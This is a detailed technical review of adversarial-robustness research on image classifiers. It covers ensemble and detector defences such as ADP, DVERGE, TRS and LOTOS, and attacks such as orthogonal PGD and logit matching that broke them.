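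Four separate networks each predict a quarter of the bits. Each bit splits the ten classes into two groups, so one network might learn to separate dogs, ships and frogs from trucks, cats and birds, while another learns different groupings. The system compares the predicted bits with each class's codeword and picks the class that matches best. With 32 bits, an attacker who flipped all eight bits from one network and left the others alone could at most make a wrong class tie with the right one.

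On CIFAR-10, the 32-bit ensemble scored 89.1% on unmodified images and 57.4% under PGD at ε = 0.031. In the same test, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which had about 17 times as many parameters, scored 87.1% and 47.0%. NeurIPS 2019 accepted the paper and described the results as "very promising" in its published summary of the reviews.

Neither part of the idea did much alone. Under PGD, a single network with a 16-bit code scored 9.9%, and separate networks with ordinary one-per-class outputs scored 10.0%. Combining the two gave 51.5%. In hindsight, the jump suggests that the attack had stopped working on the combined system.

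Verma and Swami ran a check that should have revealed the problem. They plotted accuracy against the budget and took the sharp fall around ε = 0.5 on MNIST as "crucial evidence" that their defence wasn't masking gradients. But accuracy at that budget should be about 10%, no better than guessing, and Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that it was still nearly 40%.

They found the likely cause in the code. Each network's raw outputs passed through an S-shaped function that squeezes them into a fixed range. The program then took logarithms, turned the results into probabilities, and took logarithms again to compute the loss for the attack. These steps are very sensitive to rounding. For example, if the S-shaped function is the hyperbolic tangent, a raw output of 10 becomes 0.999999996, which single precision rounds to exactly 1. The computed slope there is zero, so the gradient vanishes even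 though changing the image would still change the raw output.

Tramèr and colleagues removed the squeezing function and the extra logarithm from the attack and replaced cross-entropy with a loss that compares the raw class scores. Accuracy at ε = 0.031 fell below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, ran each attack five times, and counted a success at any of the 100 steps instead of only the last. This brought accuracy below 5%.

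*Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) trained the ensemble's networks jointly and reported accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 up to 17.4 points higher than Verma and Swami's method. This is weak evidence, because Verma and Swami's own score was inflated and the same attacks may have failed on both defences. Work on output codes has continued with *Contrastive ECOC* (2025), which proposes learning the codes themselves.

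### EMPIR: members with different precision

*EMPIR* (Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran, 2020) uses an ensemble whose members differ in numerical precision. A network normally stores its weights and internal values as 32-bit numbers. With two bits, a value can take only four levels, such as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Earlier studies had found that such low-precision networks resist attacks better, possibly because rounding removes small changes, but they are less accurate on ordinary images. EMPIR combines one full-precision network with two low-precision ones and takes a majority vote, using less than 25% extra computation and memory.

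Sen and colleagues reported that EMPIR raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by an average of 15.2 points across four attacks. Most of the gain came from the Carlini-Wagner attack, where accuracy rose from 13.4% to 48.5%. Under PGD it rose only from 10.7% to 13.6%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. The perturbation budget was 0.1, more than three times the usual one, so low scores are unsurprising.

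EMPIR also scored higher than PGD adversarial training, but Sen and colleagues had trained the adversarial training network on perturbations of up to 0.3, nearly ten times the usual 8/255. That network scored 8.5% under PGD, so it was a poor example of what adversarial training can do.

In the same results, single-step FGSM lowered EMPIR's accuracy to 20.5%, while 40 steps of BIM lowered it only to 24.6%, which is a warning sign.

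Like rounding, a majority vote gives no usable gradient, so Sen and colleagues averaged the gradients of only those members that had voted for the winning class. This is reasonable for one step, but over many steps it can make the attack inconsistent. Once one member changes its vote, the attack uses only the gradients of the other two, and later steps may change the first member's vote back.

Tramèr and colleagues averaged the class probabilities of all three members and ran PGD on the average for 100 steps. They knew that the average doesn't always match the vote. If two members give "truck" 60% and "dog" 40%, and the third gives "dog" 100%, the vote is "truck" but the average favours "dog". They planned to try a better attack if this one failed, but it cut accuracy to 1.5% at ε = 0.031, less than a third of the original budget. The code already included a smooth approximation of the rounding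 inside the coarse networks, so the gradients were usable. They changed both the loss and the number of steps, so their test doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Unfinished attacks and broken gradients

The original attacks on ADP and on the output codes both missed existing adversarial images, but they needed different repairs. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) developed automatic checks to tell such cases apart. They tested ADP but not the output codes. They also tested defensive distillation, an older defence with a numerical fault similar to that of the output codes. Defensive distillation trains a network to be so certain that the gradient of its cross-entropy loss vanishes. The table shows accuracy on 100 images for each defence.

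| Attack | ADP, CIFAR-10 | Distillation, MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Original PGD | 48% | 95% |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 0% | 99% |
| APGD with a loss on the logits | 0% | 0% |
| PGD after the appropriate repair | 0% | 1% |

The automatic step size in AutoAttack's APGD was enough to break ADP with either loss, and so was running ordinary PGD for 100 steps instead of ten. Against distillation, a better search did not help as long as the loss gave no gradient, and the attack succeeded only when it used the logits.

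Pintor and colleagues also measured how much the loss changes when an image moves by a tiny random amount. The average change was 0.014% for ADP, even less than the 0.059% for an adversarially trained network, and 41% for k-Winners-Take-All. ADP's gradients were therefore both present and smooth. (Their separate warning that the ADP attack hadn't converged means less than it seems to. It looks for progress during the last ten steps, and the original attack had only ten.)

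They report a budget of 0.031 for these tests. The drop to 0% is plausible at that budget, but the starting figure of 48% is hard to explain, because Pang and colleagues had measured 30.4% with a similar attack at the smaller budget of 0.02. The contrast with distillation doesn't depend on the exact budget, since longer attacks also broke ADP at 0.01.

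## Ensembles with different gradients, 2019 to 2026

ADP made the members of an ensemble disagree in their predictions for the wrong classes, but it didn't stop the same change to an image from fooling all of them. From 2019, other researchers tried to give the members different weaknesses by training them to have different gradients or to depend on different details of the image. This greatly reduced the transfer of attacks between members, but it helped much less against an attacker with white-box access to the whole ensemble. Most of the white-box robustness of later ensembles comes from adversarial training.

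### Gradient alignment loss

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, trained ensemble members so that their loss gradients point in different directions. If two members have nearly the same gradient, a change to an image that raises one member's loss will probably raise the other's too. They compared gradient directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for those at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

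Ideally, training would lower the highest similarity between any two members. But that maximum depends on only one pair at a time, which makes training slow, so they used a smooth substitute called gradient alignment loss (GAL):

GAL = log Σ exp( cos(∇ₓLₐ, ∇ₓL_b) )

The sum runs over all pairs of members a and b. Training minimises the members' average cross-entropy loss plus 0.5 × GAL. With two members, the similarity could in principle reach −1. Five gradients can't all oppose each other, so their highest pairwise similarity can't fall below −0.25.

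Kariyappa and Qureshi also had to replace the networks' usual activation function, ReLU. It outputs zero for any negative input, which fills the gradients with zeros and leaves too little gradient information for GAL to be effective. They used leaky ReLU instead, which outputs a small fraction of any negative input. They also added random noise to the training images so that the gradients would differ around each image as well as at the image itself.

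They tested GAL only against transfer attacks, in which the attacker trained a separate ensemble with the same design on the same data and crafted the adversarial images against that one. The table shows the lowest accuracy under any of five attacks for ensembles of five ResNet-20s (small standard networks) on CIFAR-10.

| Training | No attack | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 8.6% | 3.2% |
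| GAL | 84.0% | 50.0% | 11.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 87.9% | 65.9% | 30.5% |
| Both | 84.7% | 71.3% | 46.3% |

Ensemble adversarial training, an older method, trains on FGSM images generated from a fixed, separately trained network. By itself it did better than GAL and reduced clean accuracy less, but adding GAL improved it further, especially at the larger budget.

GAL is likely to help less against a white-box attacker. The three linear classifiers in the discussion of ADP already had gradients roughly at right angles, yet fooling all three took only twice the budget of fooling one. For eight such classifiers, the same calculation gives about 3.7 times the budget. The changes that fool an ordinary CIFAR-10 network are so small that changes 3.7 times as large are still very small.

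### DVERGE

*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) started from a theory about why adversarial images transfer between networks. In this theory, networks rely partly on "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well but mean nothing to people and change easily. Networks trained on the same photographs tend to learn the same features, so they share weaknesses.

DVERGE starts with ordinary trained networks and then repeats these steps:

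1. Take two training images, for example a truck and a dog.
2. For each member, search within a budget around the truck for an image that produces nearly the same values as the dog in one of that member's hidden layers. The result still looks like a truck, but that member reacts to it as if it were a dog.
3. Train each member to answer "truck" on the images made from all the other members.

An earlier version of the objective only rewarded members for not predicting "dog". That reward has no upper limit, so training could become unstable. Training members to predict the correct label instead fixed this.

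In adversarial training, a network trains on images that fool it, so it has to stop relying on non-robust features. A DVERGE member can keep some of these features as long as the other members rely on different ones. This helps accuracy on clean images, but each member is still easy to fool on its own.

Attacks transferred between members much less often. In an ensemble of three, at a budget of 0.03, only 3% to 6% of the images that fooled one member also fooled another. The figure was 60% to 70% for ADP and over 80% for two of the three GAL members.

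Yang and colleagues then attacked whole ensembles of eight ResNet-20s. For the transfer test, they used ordinary ensembles to make 30 adversarial versions of each image, and counted the image as correct only if none of the 30 fooled the ensemble being tested. The white-box test used PGD with 50 steps and five random starts.

| Ensemble of eight | No attack | Transfer, ε = 0.01 | Transfer, ε = 0.03 | White-box, ε = 0.01 | White-box, ε = 0.03 |
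|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 9.7% | 0% | 2.8% | 0% |
| ADP | 93.4% | 21.2% | 0% | 12.7% | 2.5% |
| GAL | 92.4% | 75.1% | 21.7% | 38.8% | 0.9% |
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 85.2% | 65.0% | 56.5% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 78.2% | 74.9% | 70.9% | 48.9% |
| DVERGE and adversarial training | 85.0% | 82.8% | 76.8% | 72.3% | 40.8% |

At 0.03, which is close to the usual 8/255, DVERGE kept 65.0% accuracy under transfer and only 10.7% under a white-box attack. The white-box gain at 0.01 is large and seems to be real, since running PGD for 1,000 steps instead of 50 lowered DVERGE's accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The original ADP result had collapsed under exactly that kind of check. (ADP's white-box score at 0.03 is higher than its transfer score, which is a sign of gradient masking.)

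The transfer figures also overstate robustness, because the attacker used ordinary ensembles as substitutes. An attacker who knows the defence can train a substitute with the same defence. When Yang and colleagues tried this, DVERGE's accuracy at 0.03 fell from 65.0% to 32.0%, and GAL's fell from 21.7% to 5.4%.

Adding adversarial training to DVERGE raised white-box accuracy at 0.03 from 10.7% to 40.8%, but adversarial training alone reached 48.9%. The combination had 5.6 points better clean accuracy and was slightly ahead under transfer. Yang and colleagues think its white-box accuracy was lower because a network of fixed size that learns more non-robust features has less room for robust ones. The number of members made almost no difference to an ensemble that used only adversarial training. Its white-box accuracy at 0.03 was 48.2% with three members and 48.9% with eight.

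### Why the loss also has to be smooth

*TRS* (2021) argues that GAL fails because different gradients are not enough. GAL compares the members' gradients at and near the training images. If the loss is sharply curved, the gradients can change direction considerably a short distance from those points, where the members may share a weakness.

The paper gives an upper limit on transfer between two models. Suppose the attacker can move an image by a Euclidean distance of up to ε and wants both models to give the same chosen wrong answer. If the attack always succeeds on the model it was made for, the probability that it fools both is at most

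(ξ₁ + ξ₂) / ( ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε² )

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the two models' average losses on unmodified images, and ℓ is the lowest loss either model has on an unmodified image when the chosen wrong class is used as the label. B is the greatest length of either model's gradient, and S is the highest cosine similarity between the two gradients. Moving the image by a distance d changes the gradient by at most βd, so a small β means a smooth loss. The formula applies only when the denominator is positive.

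Suppose ξ₁ + ξ₂ = 0.1, ℓ = 5 and εB = 2. If the loss doesn't curve (β = 0) and the gradients can be identical (S = 1), the limit is 0.1/1, or 10%. With gradients at right angles (S = 0), it falls to about 6%. But if the loss curves enough that βε² = 1.5, the limit with gradients at right angles rises above 100% and no longer rules anything out. An ensemble without smooth losses therefore loses the guarantee, though it won't necessarily fail.

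TRS therefore adds two terms to the training loss for each pair of members:

λₐ · |cos(∇L₁, ∇L₂)| + λ_b · max over x̂ near x of ( ‖∇L₁(x̂)‖ + ‖∇L₂(x̂)‖ )

Because the first term uses an absolute value, it is smallest when the members' gradients are at right angles. If two members have exactly opposite gradients, any small change that hurts one helps the other, and the paper treats such members as contradictory rather than diverse. The second term uses PGD to search near each training image for the point where the gradients are longest, then shortens them there. Short gradients are a practical substitute for a small β, which is hard to control directly.

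This search makes TRS similar to adversarial training, and slow to train. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training images took 1,292 seconds, compared with 350 for DVERGE and 139 for GAL. The table shows the results for ensembles of three ResNet-20s, using 50-step PGD for the white-box test.

| Ensemble of three | No attack | Transfer, ε = 0.02 | Transfer, ε = 0.03 | White-box, ε = 0.01 | White-box, ε = 0.02 |
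|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAL | 88.3% | 58.9% | 39.1% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 91.9% | 69.0% | 49.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| TRS | 86.7% | 76.1% | 65.8% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

TRS does best on every measure except clean accuracy, but at a perturbation size of 0.02 its accuracy is still five times higher under transfer attacks than under the white-box attack.

The smoothness term accounted for nearly all of the robustness to white-box PGD. At a budget of 0.02, an ensemble trained with only the gradient term scored 0.0%, one with only the smoothness term scored 13.8%, and the full version scored 15.1%. The gradient-only ensemble had scored 35.0% against FGSM at twice that budget, so testing with only a one-step attack would have greatly overstated its robustness.

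Adding TRS to adversarial training made little difference at the larger of the two budgets tested. Under PGD at 0.02, the ensemble's accuracy was 76.1% with adversarial training alone and 76.6% with both, measured on the CIFAR-10 images it classified correctly before the attack. At 0.01, the figures were 88.4% and 90.7%.

### When smoother members fail together

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *LOTOS*, made networks smoother by limiting how much each layer could amplify a change in its input. At a limit of 1, a layer never moves two inputs further apart. The researchers trained ensembles of three ResNet-18s with different limits. Tighter limits made the individual networks more robust but also made attacks transfer between them more often.

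They suggest that networks with tight limits have less freedom to differ, and so end up with similar decision boundaries. They also prove that if each model's loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, an attack of size ε can widen the gap between the two models' average losses by at most 2Lε. With a small L, the attack must therefore affect both models similarly. This only weakly supports their explanation, because a small L also limits how much the attack can raise either loss, so the effects might be similar simply because neither model is harmed much.

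This result and the TRS result can both be true because the papers define transfer differently. TRS counts the images that fool both models as a share of all images, while LOTOS counts them as a share of the images that fool the model under attack. Suppose an attack fools one model on 80% of images, and half of those also fool a second model. If smoothing reduces the 80% to 50%, but 70% of those now fool the second model, transfer falls from 40% to 35% by the TRS definition and rises from 50% to 70% by the LOTOS one. Some of the rise that LOTOS reports may also be a selection effect, since the images that still fool a more robust network are probably the easiest to attack.

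Even so, the experiments support the claim that an ensemble gains little when its members are similar. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested networks without batch normalisation, a common component that interferes with the limits. Under transferred attacks, a single network with a limit of 1 scored 26.2%, three together 26.4%, and nine 27.5%.

Their remedy, LOTOS, penalises a layer in one member if it responds strongly to the direction of change that the corresponding layer in another member amplifies most. Applying the penalty to only the first layer works about as well as applying it to every layer, so the members can have different designs. With LOTOS, accuracy in the same test rose to 32.2% for three members and 45.1% for nine.

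The gains were smaller in more realistic settings. With batch normalisation, three ordinary ResNet-18s scored 30.3%, adding the limits raised this to 35.2%, and LOTOS raised it to 36.3%. With adversarial training, the corresponding scores were 60.1%, 60.9% and 61.7%. The researchers tested whole ensembles only on transferred images, and used white-box attacks only on individual members, to measure transfer between them. DVERGE lost most of its accuracy when the attacker switched from transfer to a white-box attack, so the LOTOS figures are weak evidence of how well these ensembles would resist one.

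### Splitting the error into parts

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning*, asked what kind of diversity an ensemble needs. Without an attacker, the squared error of the averaged prediction is known to equal the members' average squared error minus the variance of their predictions, so for a given average error, more disagreement always lowers the ensemble's error.

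With an attacker, Guo and colleagues prove that calculating the benefit exactly is NP-hard even for two networks, which means that no efficient method is known and there probably isn't one. They therefore assume that each network's output changes linearly within the budget. Let eⱼ be the error of member j's output on the unmodified image and gⱼ the size of its gradient. (Under an ℓ∞ budget, the size is the sum of the gradient's absolute values.) The attacker can then shift the output by at most εgⱼ, so the worst squared error is

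(|eⱼ| + εgⱼ)² = eⱼ² + 2ε|eⱼ|gⱼ + ε²gⱼ²

The same formula holds for the ensemble, with the error e and gradient size g of the averaged output. Subtracting the ensemble's worst error from the members' average worst error leaves three terms:

- Prediction diversity: the average of eⱼ² minus e²
- Cross diversity: 2ε times (the average of |eⱼ|gⱼ minus |e|g)
- Gradient diversity: ε² times (the average of gⱼ² minus g²)

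Suppose two members both overestimate by 0.1 and an attacker can shift either output by 0.4. Each member's worst squared error is 0.5² = 0.25. If their gradients are at right angles and the budget is Euclidean, the attacker can shift the average by only 0.28, and the ensemble's worst squared error is about 0.15. Gradient diversity accounts for 0.08 of the improvement and cross diversity for 0.02. Prediction diversity contributes nothing because the members make the same error before the attack.

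The size of the averaged gradient depends on the lengths of the individual gradients as well as their cosine similarity, which GAL uses. Guo and colleagues constructed two pairs of functions with the same cosine similarity and the same average worst error. The worst error of one ensemble was 8 and that of the other about 7.2, because the gradients had different lengths. Their analysis assumes linear outputs, so it leaves out the curvature that TRS tries to control.

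Their method, AdvEOAP, trains each member on adversarial images made against that member. It also applies the two diversity terms from ADP to the members' predictions on those images, whereas ADP applied them to predictions on unmodified images. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy at 0.03 for ensembles of eight ResNet-20s. It includes iGAT, a method from *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) that divides adversarial images made against the whole ensemble among its members.

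| Ensemble of eight | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| GAL | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ADP | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DVERGE | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| iGAT, combined with ADP | 18.0% | 12.1% |
| TRS | 37.5% | 32.6% |
| ADP with adversarial training | 46.8% | 42.2% |
| AdvEOAP | 53.0% | 47.9% |

TRS does far better in this comparison than in its original tests, where three members scored 15.1% at the smaller budget of 0.02. Having more members may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. The iGAT ensemble scored only 20.0% even against FGSM, which is surprisingly low for a method that uses adversarial training, so this version may have been poorly trained.

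Guo and colleagues ran more thorough tests than most earlier work on diverse ensembles. They used AutoAttack, MORA (which adjusts the weight given to each ensemble member) and five attacks based on BPDA or EOT. One of the five reduced the accuracy of AdvEOAP to 42.0% and that of ADP with adversarial training to 40.8%, which cut the gap between them from 5.7 points to 1.2. If that attack followed the same rules as the others, AutoAttack had overestimated AdvEOAP's robustness by about six points.

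The diversity terms add little. Under APGD, AdvEOAP scored 50.8% without them and 52.0% with them, so nearly all of its robustness comes from adversarial training.

### Choosing one member at random

A randomised ensemble picks one member at random to classify each image, so unlike randomised smoothing it takes no more compute to run than a single network. The attacker has to choose how to change the image before knowing which member will classify it, and so tries to fool as many members as possible.

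The standard attack runs PGD on the members' average loss, which can fail badly if their gradients conflict. Suppose an ensemble classifies each image with one of two members, picked at random with equal probability. Both members give the correct class a score of 3, and the attacker can move each of two pixel values by up to one unit. Raising the first by one unit lowers member A's score by 4 but raises member B's by 4, while raising the second lowers both scores by 1. The first pixel value has no effect on the average score, so PGD changes only the second. Both scores fall to 2, and both members still answer correctly. If the attacker instead ignores B and raises both values, A's score falls to −2, and the ensemble is wrong half the time.

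*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) introduced an attack called ARC that avoids this problem. ARC goes through the members one at a time, looks for a change to the image that fools the current member, and keeps it only if the ensemble's average error rises. These changes can add up until they fool every member. ARC broke randomised ensembles that had withstood PGD on the average loss, and Dbouk and Shanbhag concluded that these ensembles were more vulnerable than a single adversarially trained network.

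The same issue matters for DRIFT, the 2025 defence mentioned earlier for its JPEG compression tests. It places a randomly chosen filter in front of the classifier and trains the filters to have different gradients and different outputs. The DRIFT paper tests the defence with adaptive white-box attacks and reports large gains on ImageNet. But averaging can mislead an attacker when a defence chooses randomly among filters with conflicting gradients, so an attack like ARC, which targets the filters one at a time, would be a particularly useful test.

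## Detectors since 2019 and attacks that fool classifier and detector together

Carlini and Wagner's attacks on ten early detectors in 2017 changed how researchers tested new ones. Several later designers attacked their own detectors using full knowledge of how the detectors worked, and still reported high detection rates. Other researchers then cut some of those rates to almost zero. Finding one small change to an image that fools both a classifier and a detector is harder than finding one that fools the classifier alone, and the designers' attacks often searched poorly.

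### Testing an image with noise

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed a detector that adds random noise to an image and measures how the logits change. A little noise barely affects the logits of a natural photograph, but it tends to push those of an adversarial image back towards the true class.

Suppose the network answers "truck". For every other class, such as "dog", the detector computes

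shift = (truck's lead over dog on the image) − (truck's average lead over dog on noisy copies)

where the lead is the difference between the two logits. It rescales each shift by what is normal for that pair of classes, because networks confuse some pairs more easily than others. If the shift for any class exceeds a threshold, the detector rejects the image. It can also guess the original label from the class with the most unusual shift.

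Simply classifying the noisy copies would work less well. Roth and colleagues found that noise raised the probability of the true class, but on average not enough to make that class the most likely.

The detector caught nearly all adversarial images from attacks that did not take it into account. On CIFAR-10, it caught 99.1% of PGD images with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and wrongly flagged 0.2% of natural images. On five ImageNet networks, with a budget of 2/255, it caught at least 99.6% of adversarial images and wrongly flagged at most 1.9% of natural ones.

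Roth and colleagues also tested a white-box attacker who knew about the noise. This attacker used EOT, averaging the loss over 100 noisy copies at each step so that the classifier would still give the wrong answer when noise was added. The detector still caught 71.4% of the attacker's images, with a false-alarm rate of 4.5%. Roth and colleagues compared this with the dropout detector, whose detection rate Carlini and Wagner had cut to 2%.

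### Overconfident images and fragile ones

Tramèr and colleagues looked at why the attacks failed. The shift can be large because the lead on the image itself is unusually high or because the lead on the noisy copies is unusually low, and standard attacks cause one or the other. The numbers below are invented to show the pattern.

| Image that the network calls "truck" | Lead on the image | Average lead under noise | Shift |
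|---|---|---|---|
| A real truck | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| A dog, attacked with PGD | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| A dog, attacked with the smallest change that works | 0.2 | −4 | 4.2 |
| A dog, attacked with PGD averaged over noise | 30 | 25 | 5 |

PGD keeps raising the loss until it runs out of steps, even after the image is misclassified, so the network ends up far more confident in the wrong class, such as "truck", than it would be for a real truck. Attacks that look for the smallest change, such as Carlini and Wagner's, stop just across the decision boundary. There, the wrong class scores only slightly higher than the correct one, so noise easily pushes the image back across.

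The attack that Roth and colleagues designed against their own detector averages over noise, which makes the wrong answer more robust to noise but does not reduce the excessive confidence.

Tramèr and colleagues gave the attack a different goal. They picked a natural image xₜ from another class and used PGD to minimise

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²

where z(x) is the list of logits for image x. If a real truck gets a logit of 10 for "truck" and 2 for "dog", the attack looks for a slightly altered dog with the same logits. The network is then no more confident than it would be about the real truck.

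This always fooled the classifier at 8/255, and the detection rate fell to 17%. A slower version of the detector, which combined ten kinds of noise, caught only 10%. With ten tests, each has to be less sensitive to keep false alarms from adding up. When they also averaged the matching goal over the noise, the detection rate fell to 0%, lower than the false-alarm rate on natural photographs. Roth and colleagues had been right to use EOT against a randomised defence, but they had applied it to the wrong loss.

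Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently found a very similar attack. They made adversarial images whose logits matched the average for natural images in the target class, both with and without noise. The detector caught at most 2.2% of these adversarial images, even with its threshold set to reject 5% of natural images.

They then tried to repair the detector by replacing the statistical test with a small neural network that took the logits from the clean and noisy images. Trained on images from their own attack, it caught 62.7% of such images at a 5% false-alarm rate. When they added the new detector's score to the attack's loss, it caught 1.7%. After 25 rounds of attack and retraining, the detector caught 83.1% of images from the original matching attack but 2.9% of those from an attack aimed at its latest version.

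Hosseini and colleagues concluded that no detector could rely on logits. Their evidence supports this for ordinary classifiers, where small changes to the pixels can produce almost any logits an attacker wants, but supports it less strongly for adversarially trained classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues noted that matching another image's logits is hard on adversarially trained classifiers, and left open how well the detector would work with them.

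### Why a weighted sum overshoots

In an ordinary PGD attack, only one of the two requirements is difficult. The attacker uses gradients to change the classifier's answer, and clipping takes care of the budget. A detector adds a second difficult requirement. If the attacker wants the answer "truck" and the detector rejects images with a positive score g, the altered image x′ has to satisfy

classifier's answer on x′ = "truck", and g(x′) < 0

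Attackers usually combined the two in one loss and minimised

L(x′) + λ · g(x′)

where L is the classifier's loss for the label "truck" and λ is a fixed weight.

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) explained why this often fails in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. Any negative value of g is enough to pass the detector, but the sum keeps improving as g falls further, so the attack may push g from −0.1 to −5 while the classifier still outputs "dog". They call this perturbation waste, because the attack has used part of its limited perturbation budget on a goal it had already met. With a smaller λ, the attack may instead keep raising the classifier's confidence in "truck" while the detector still rejects the image.

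Some value of λ might work, but the attacker doesn't know it in advance. The best value can also change during an attack, so in the worst case no fixed weight works. The extra-class trick from 2017 avoided choosing a weight, but it still merged both goals into one loss.

### Selective and orthogonal PGD

Bryniarski and colleagues proposed two attacks that each work on one goal at a time. Selective PGD checks the classifier's output before each step. If the output isn't "truck", it takes a step to lower L, ignoring the detector. Otherwise, it takes a step to lower g, ignoring the classifier. It therefore takes no steps to raise the classifier's confidence in "truck" when that is already the output.

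The weakness of this method is that the two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions. A step that fools the classifier then makes the image easier to detect, the next step undoes this, and the attack goes back and forth.

Orthogonal PGD removes the part of each step that would affect the other goal. When it is the classifier's turn, the attack replaces the gradient ∇L with

u = ∇L − ( (∇L · ∇g) / (∇g · ∇g) ) ∇g

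The dot product ∇L · ∇g multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The subtracted term is the component of ∇L along ∇g, so the remainder is perpendicular to ∇g. In steps that target the detector, the two gradients swap roles.

Suppose an image has two pixel values, with ∇L = (4, 2) and ∇g = (−1, 1), and the attacker wants to lower both L and g. A gradient step of size 0.1 on the classifier's loss L alone changes the pixels by (−0.4, −0.2), which lowers L by about 2 but raises g by about 0.2.

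For the orthogonal step, ∇L · ∇g = −4 + 2 = −2 and ∇g · ∇g = 2, so the component to remove is −1 × (−1, 1) = (1, −1). This leaves

u = (4, 2) − (1, −1) = (3, 3)

A step of the same size now changes the pixels by (−0.3, −0.3). L falls by 1.8, so the attacker makes a tenth less progress on the classifier than before. The detector's g doesn't change, because lowering the first value raises g by as much as lowering the second reduces it.

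The cancellation is exact only for very small steps, because both gradients change as the image changes. If the two gradients are exactly opposite, the subtraction leaves nothing. But with thousands of pixel values instead of two, there are usually many directions that change one score and not the other.

### Four more detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues used these attacks on four detectors that leading conferences had accepted between 2019 and 2021 and that nobody had yet broken.

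The honeypot defence trains weaknesses into the classifier. Its designers added patterns of small squares to training images so that each pattern would push the classifier towards a particular class. A gradient attack should tend to exploit these weaknesses and produce hidden-layer values like those the patterns cause. The detector checks for such values.

Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network to recognise adversarial images from the classifier's hidden-layer values, much as Metzen and colleagues did in 2017. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier with a second one that receives a transformed version of the image. The theory is that adversarial images lie near sharply curved decision boundaries, where the two classifiers are likely to disagree. The last detector uses a technique from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in pictures. It measures how the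 brightness differences between neighbouring pixels follow one another, because an attack disturbs the usual pattern.

All the attacks were white-box and targeted, with a wrong class chosen at random for each image. An attack succeeded only if the classifier predicted that class and the detector accepted the image. The table shows the better result of the two new attacks, except for steganalysis, where Bryniarski and colleagues ran only the orthogonal attack.

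| Detector | Dataset | Highest success rate in the designers' tests | ε = 0.01, 5% false alarms | ε = 0.031, 5% false alarms | ε = 0.031, 50% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | CIFAR-10 | 13% | 83% | 100% | 86.5% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | CIFAR-10 | 9% | 93.1% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Steganalysis | ImageNet | 3% | 98.8% | 100% | 62% |

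At roughly the usual budget of 8/255, every attack succeeded at a 5% false-alarm rate. Most attacks succeeded even at the setting in the last column, where a detector rejects half of all natural images and is therefore useless in practice.

Neither selective PGD nor orthogonal PGD was always better. Against Dense Layer Analysis at ε = 0.01, selective PGD succeeded 83% of the time and orthogonal PGD only 37.4%. Orthogonal PGD may have done worse because it removes the component shared by the two gradients even when they agree, which loses progress towards fooling both the classifier and the detector. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their attacks blindly to new defences.

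The steganalysis detector's original code was hard to use, so the attackers rebuilt the detector and replaced its final stage with a small neural network. Their attack therefore tests whether the pixel statistics are useful, rather than the exact system the designers published. The attackers sent their images for the honeypots and Dense Layer Analysis to the designers of those defences, who confirmed that the attacks worked.

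### Watching the queries instead of the image

Stateful detection looks at a series of images rather than one at a time. It defends against black-box attackers, who often start from an image that the model already misclassifies and move it towards the original in small steps, checking the model's answer each time. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) reports that two common attacks of this kind need 20,000 to 35,000 queries per image against an undefended model. Ordinary users rarely send thousands of nearly identical images, so the defender can look for such a series and block the account that sent it.

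Chen, Carlini and Wagner introduced the idea in 2020. Their system compared only images sent from the same account, so an attacker could avoid detection by opening several accounts. Blacklight, published in 2022, compares each image with those from all users. It rounds the pixel values, cuts the image into short windows of neighbouring pixels, and turns each window into a fingerprint. If too many fingerprints match those of an earlier image, it flags the query.

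Attackers adapted to these detectors too. A 2023 method called OARS probes the detector to learn how much random noise stops an image from counting as similar to earlier ones, then adds that much noise to every query of an ordinary black-box attack. Lee and colleagues used a simpler method against Blacklight. They changed one randomly chosen pixel value in each window by a full rounding step, which altered nearly all the fingerprints but left most of the picture unchanged.

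Their own detector makes both tricks harder. It rounds more coarsely than Blacklight, to steps of 80 brightness levels instead of 50, and adds a secret random offset before rounding, so an attacker can't easily work out which changes will alter a fingerprint. Coarser rounding also makes the detector match more innocent images, such as successive frames from a security camera. A second stage therefore examines the probability that the model gave to one class across each group of similar images. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so this probability tends to drift over time. Lee and colleagues expect no such trend for camera frames, and they use a standard statistical test for correlation over time to separate the two cases.

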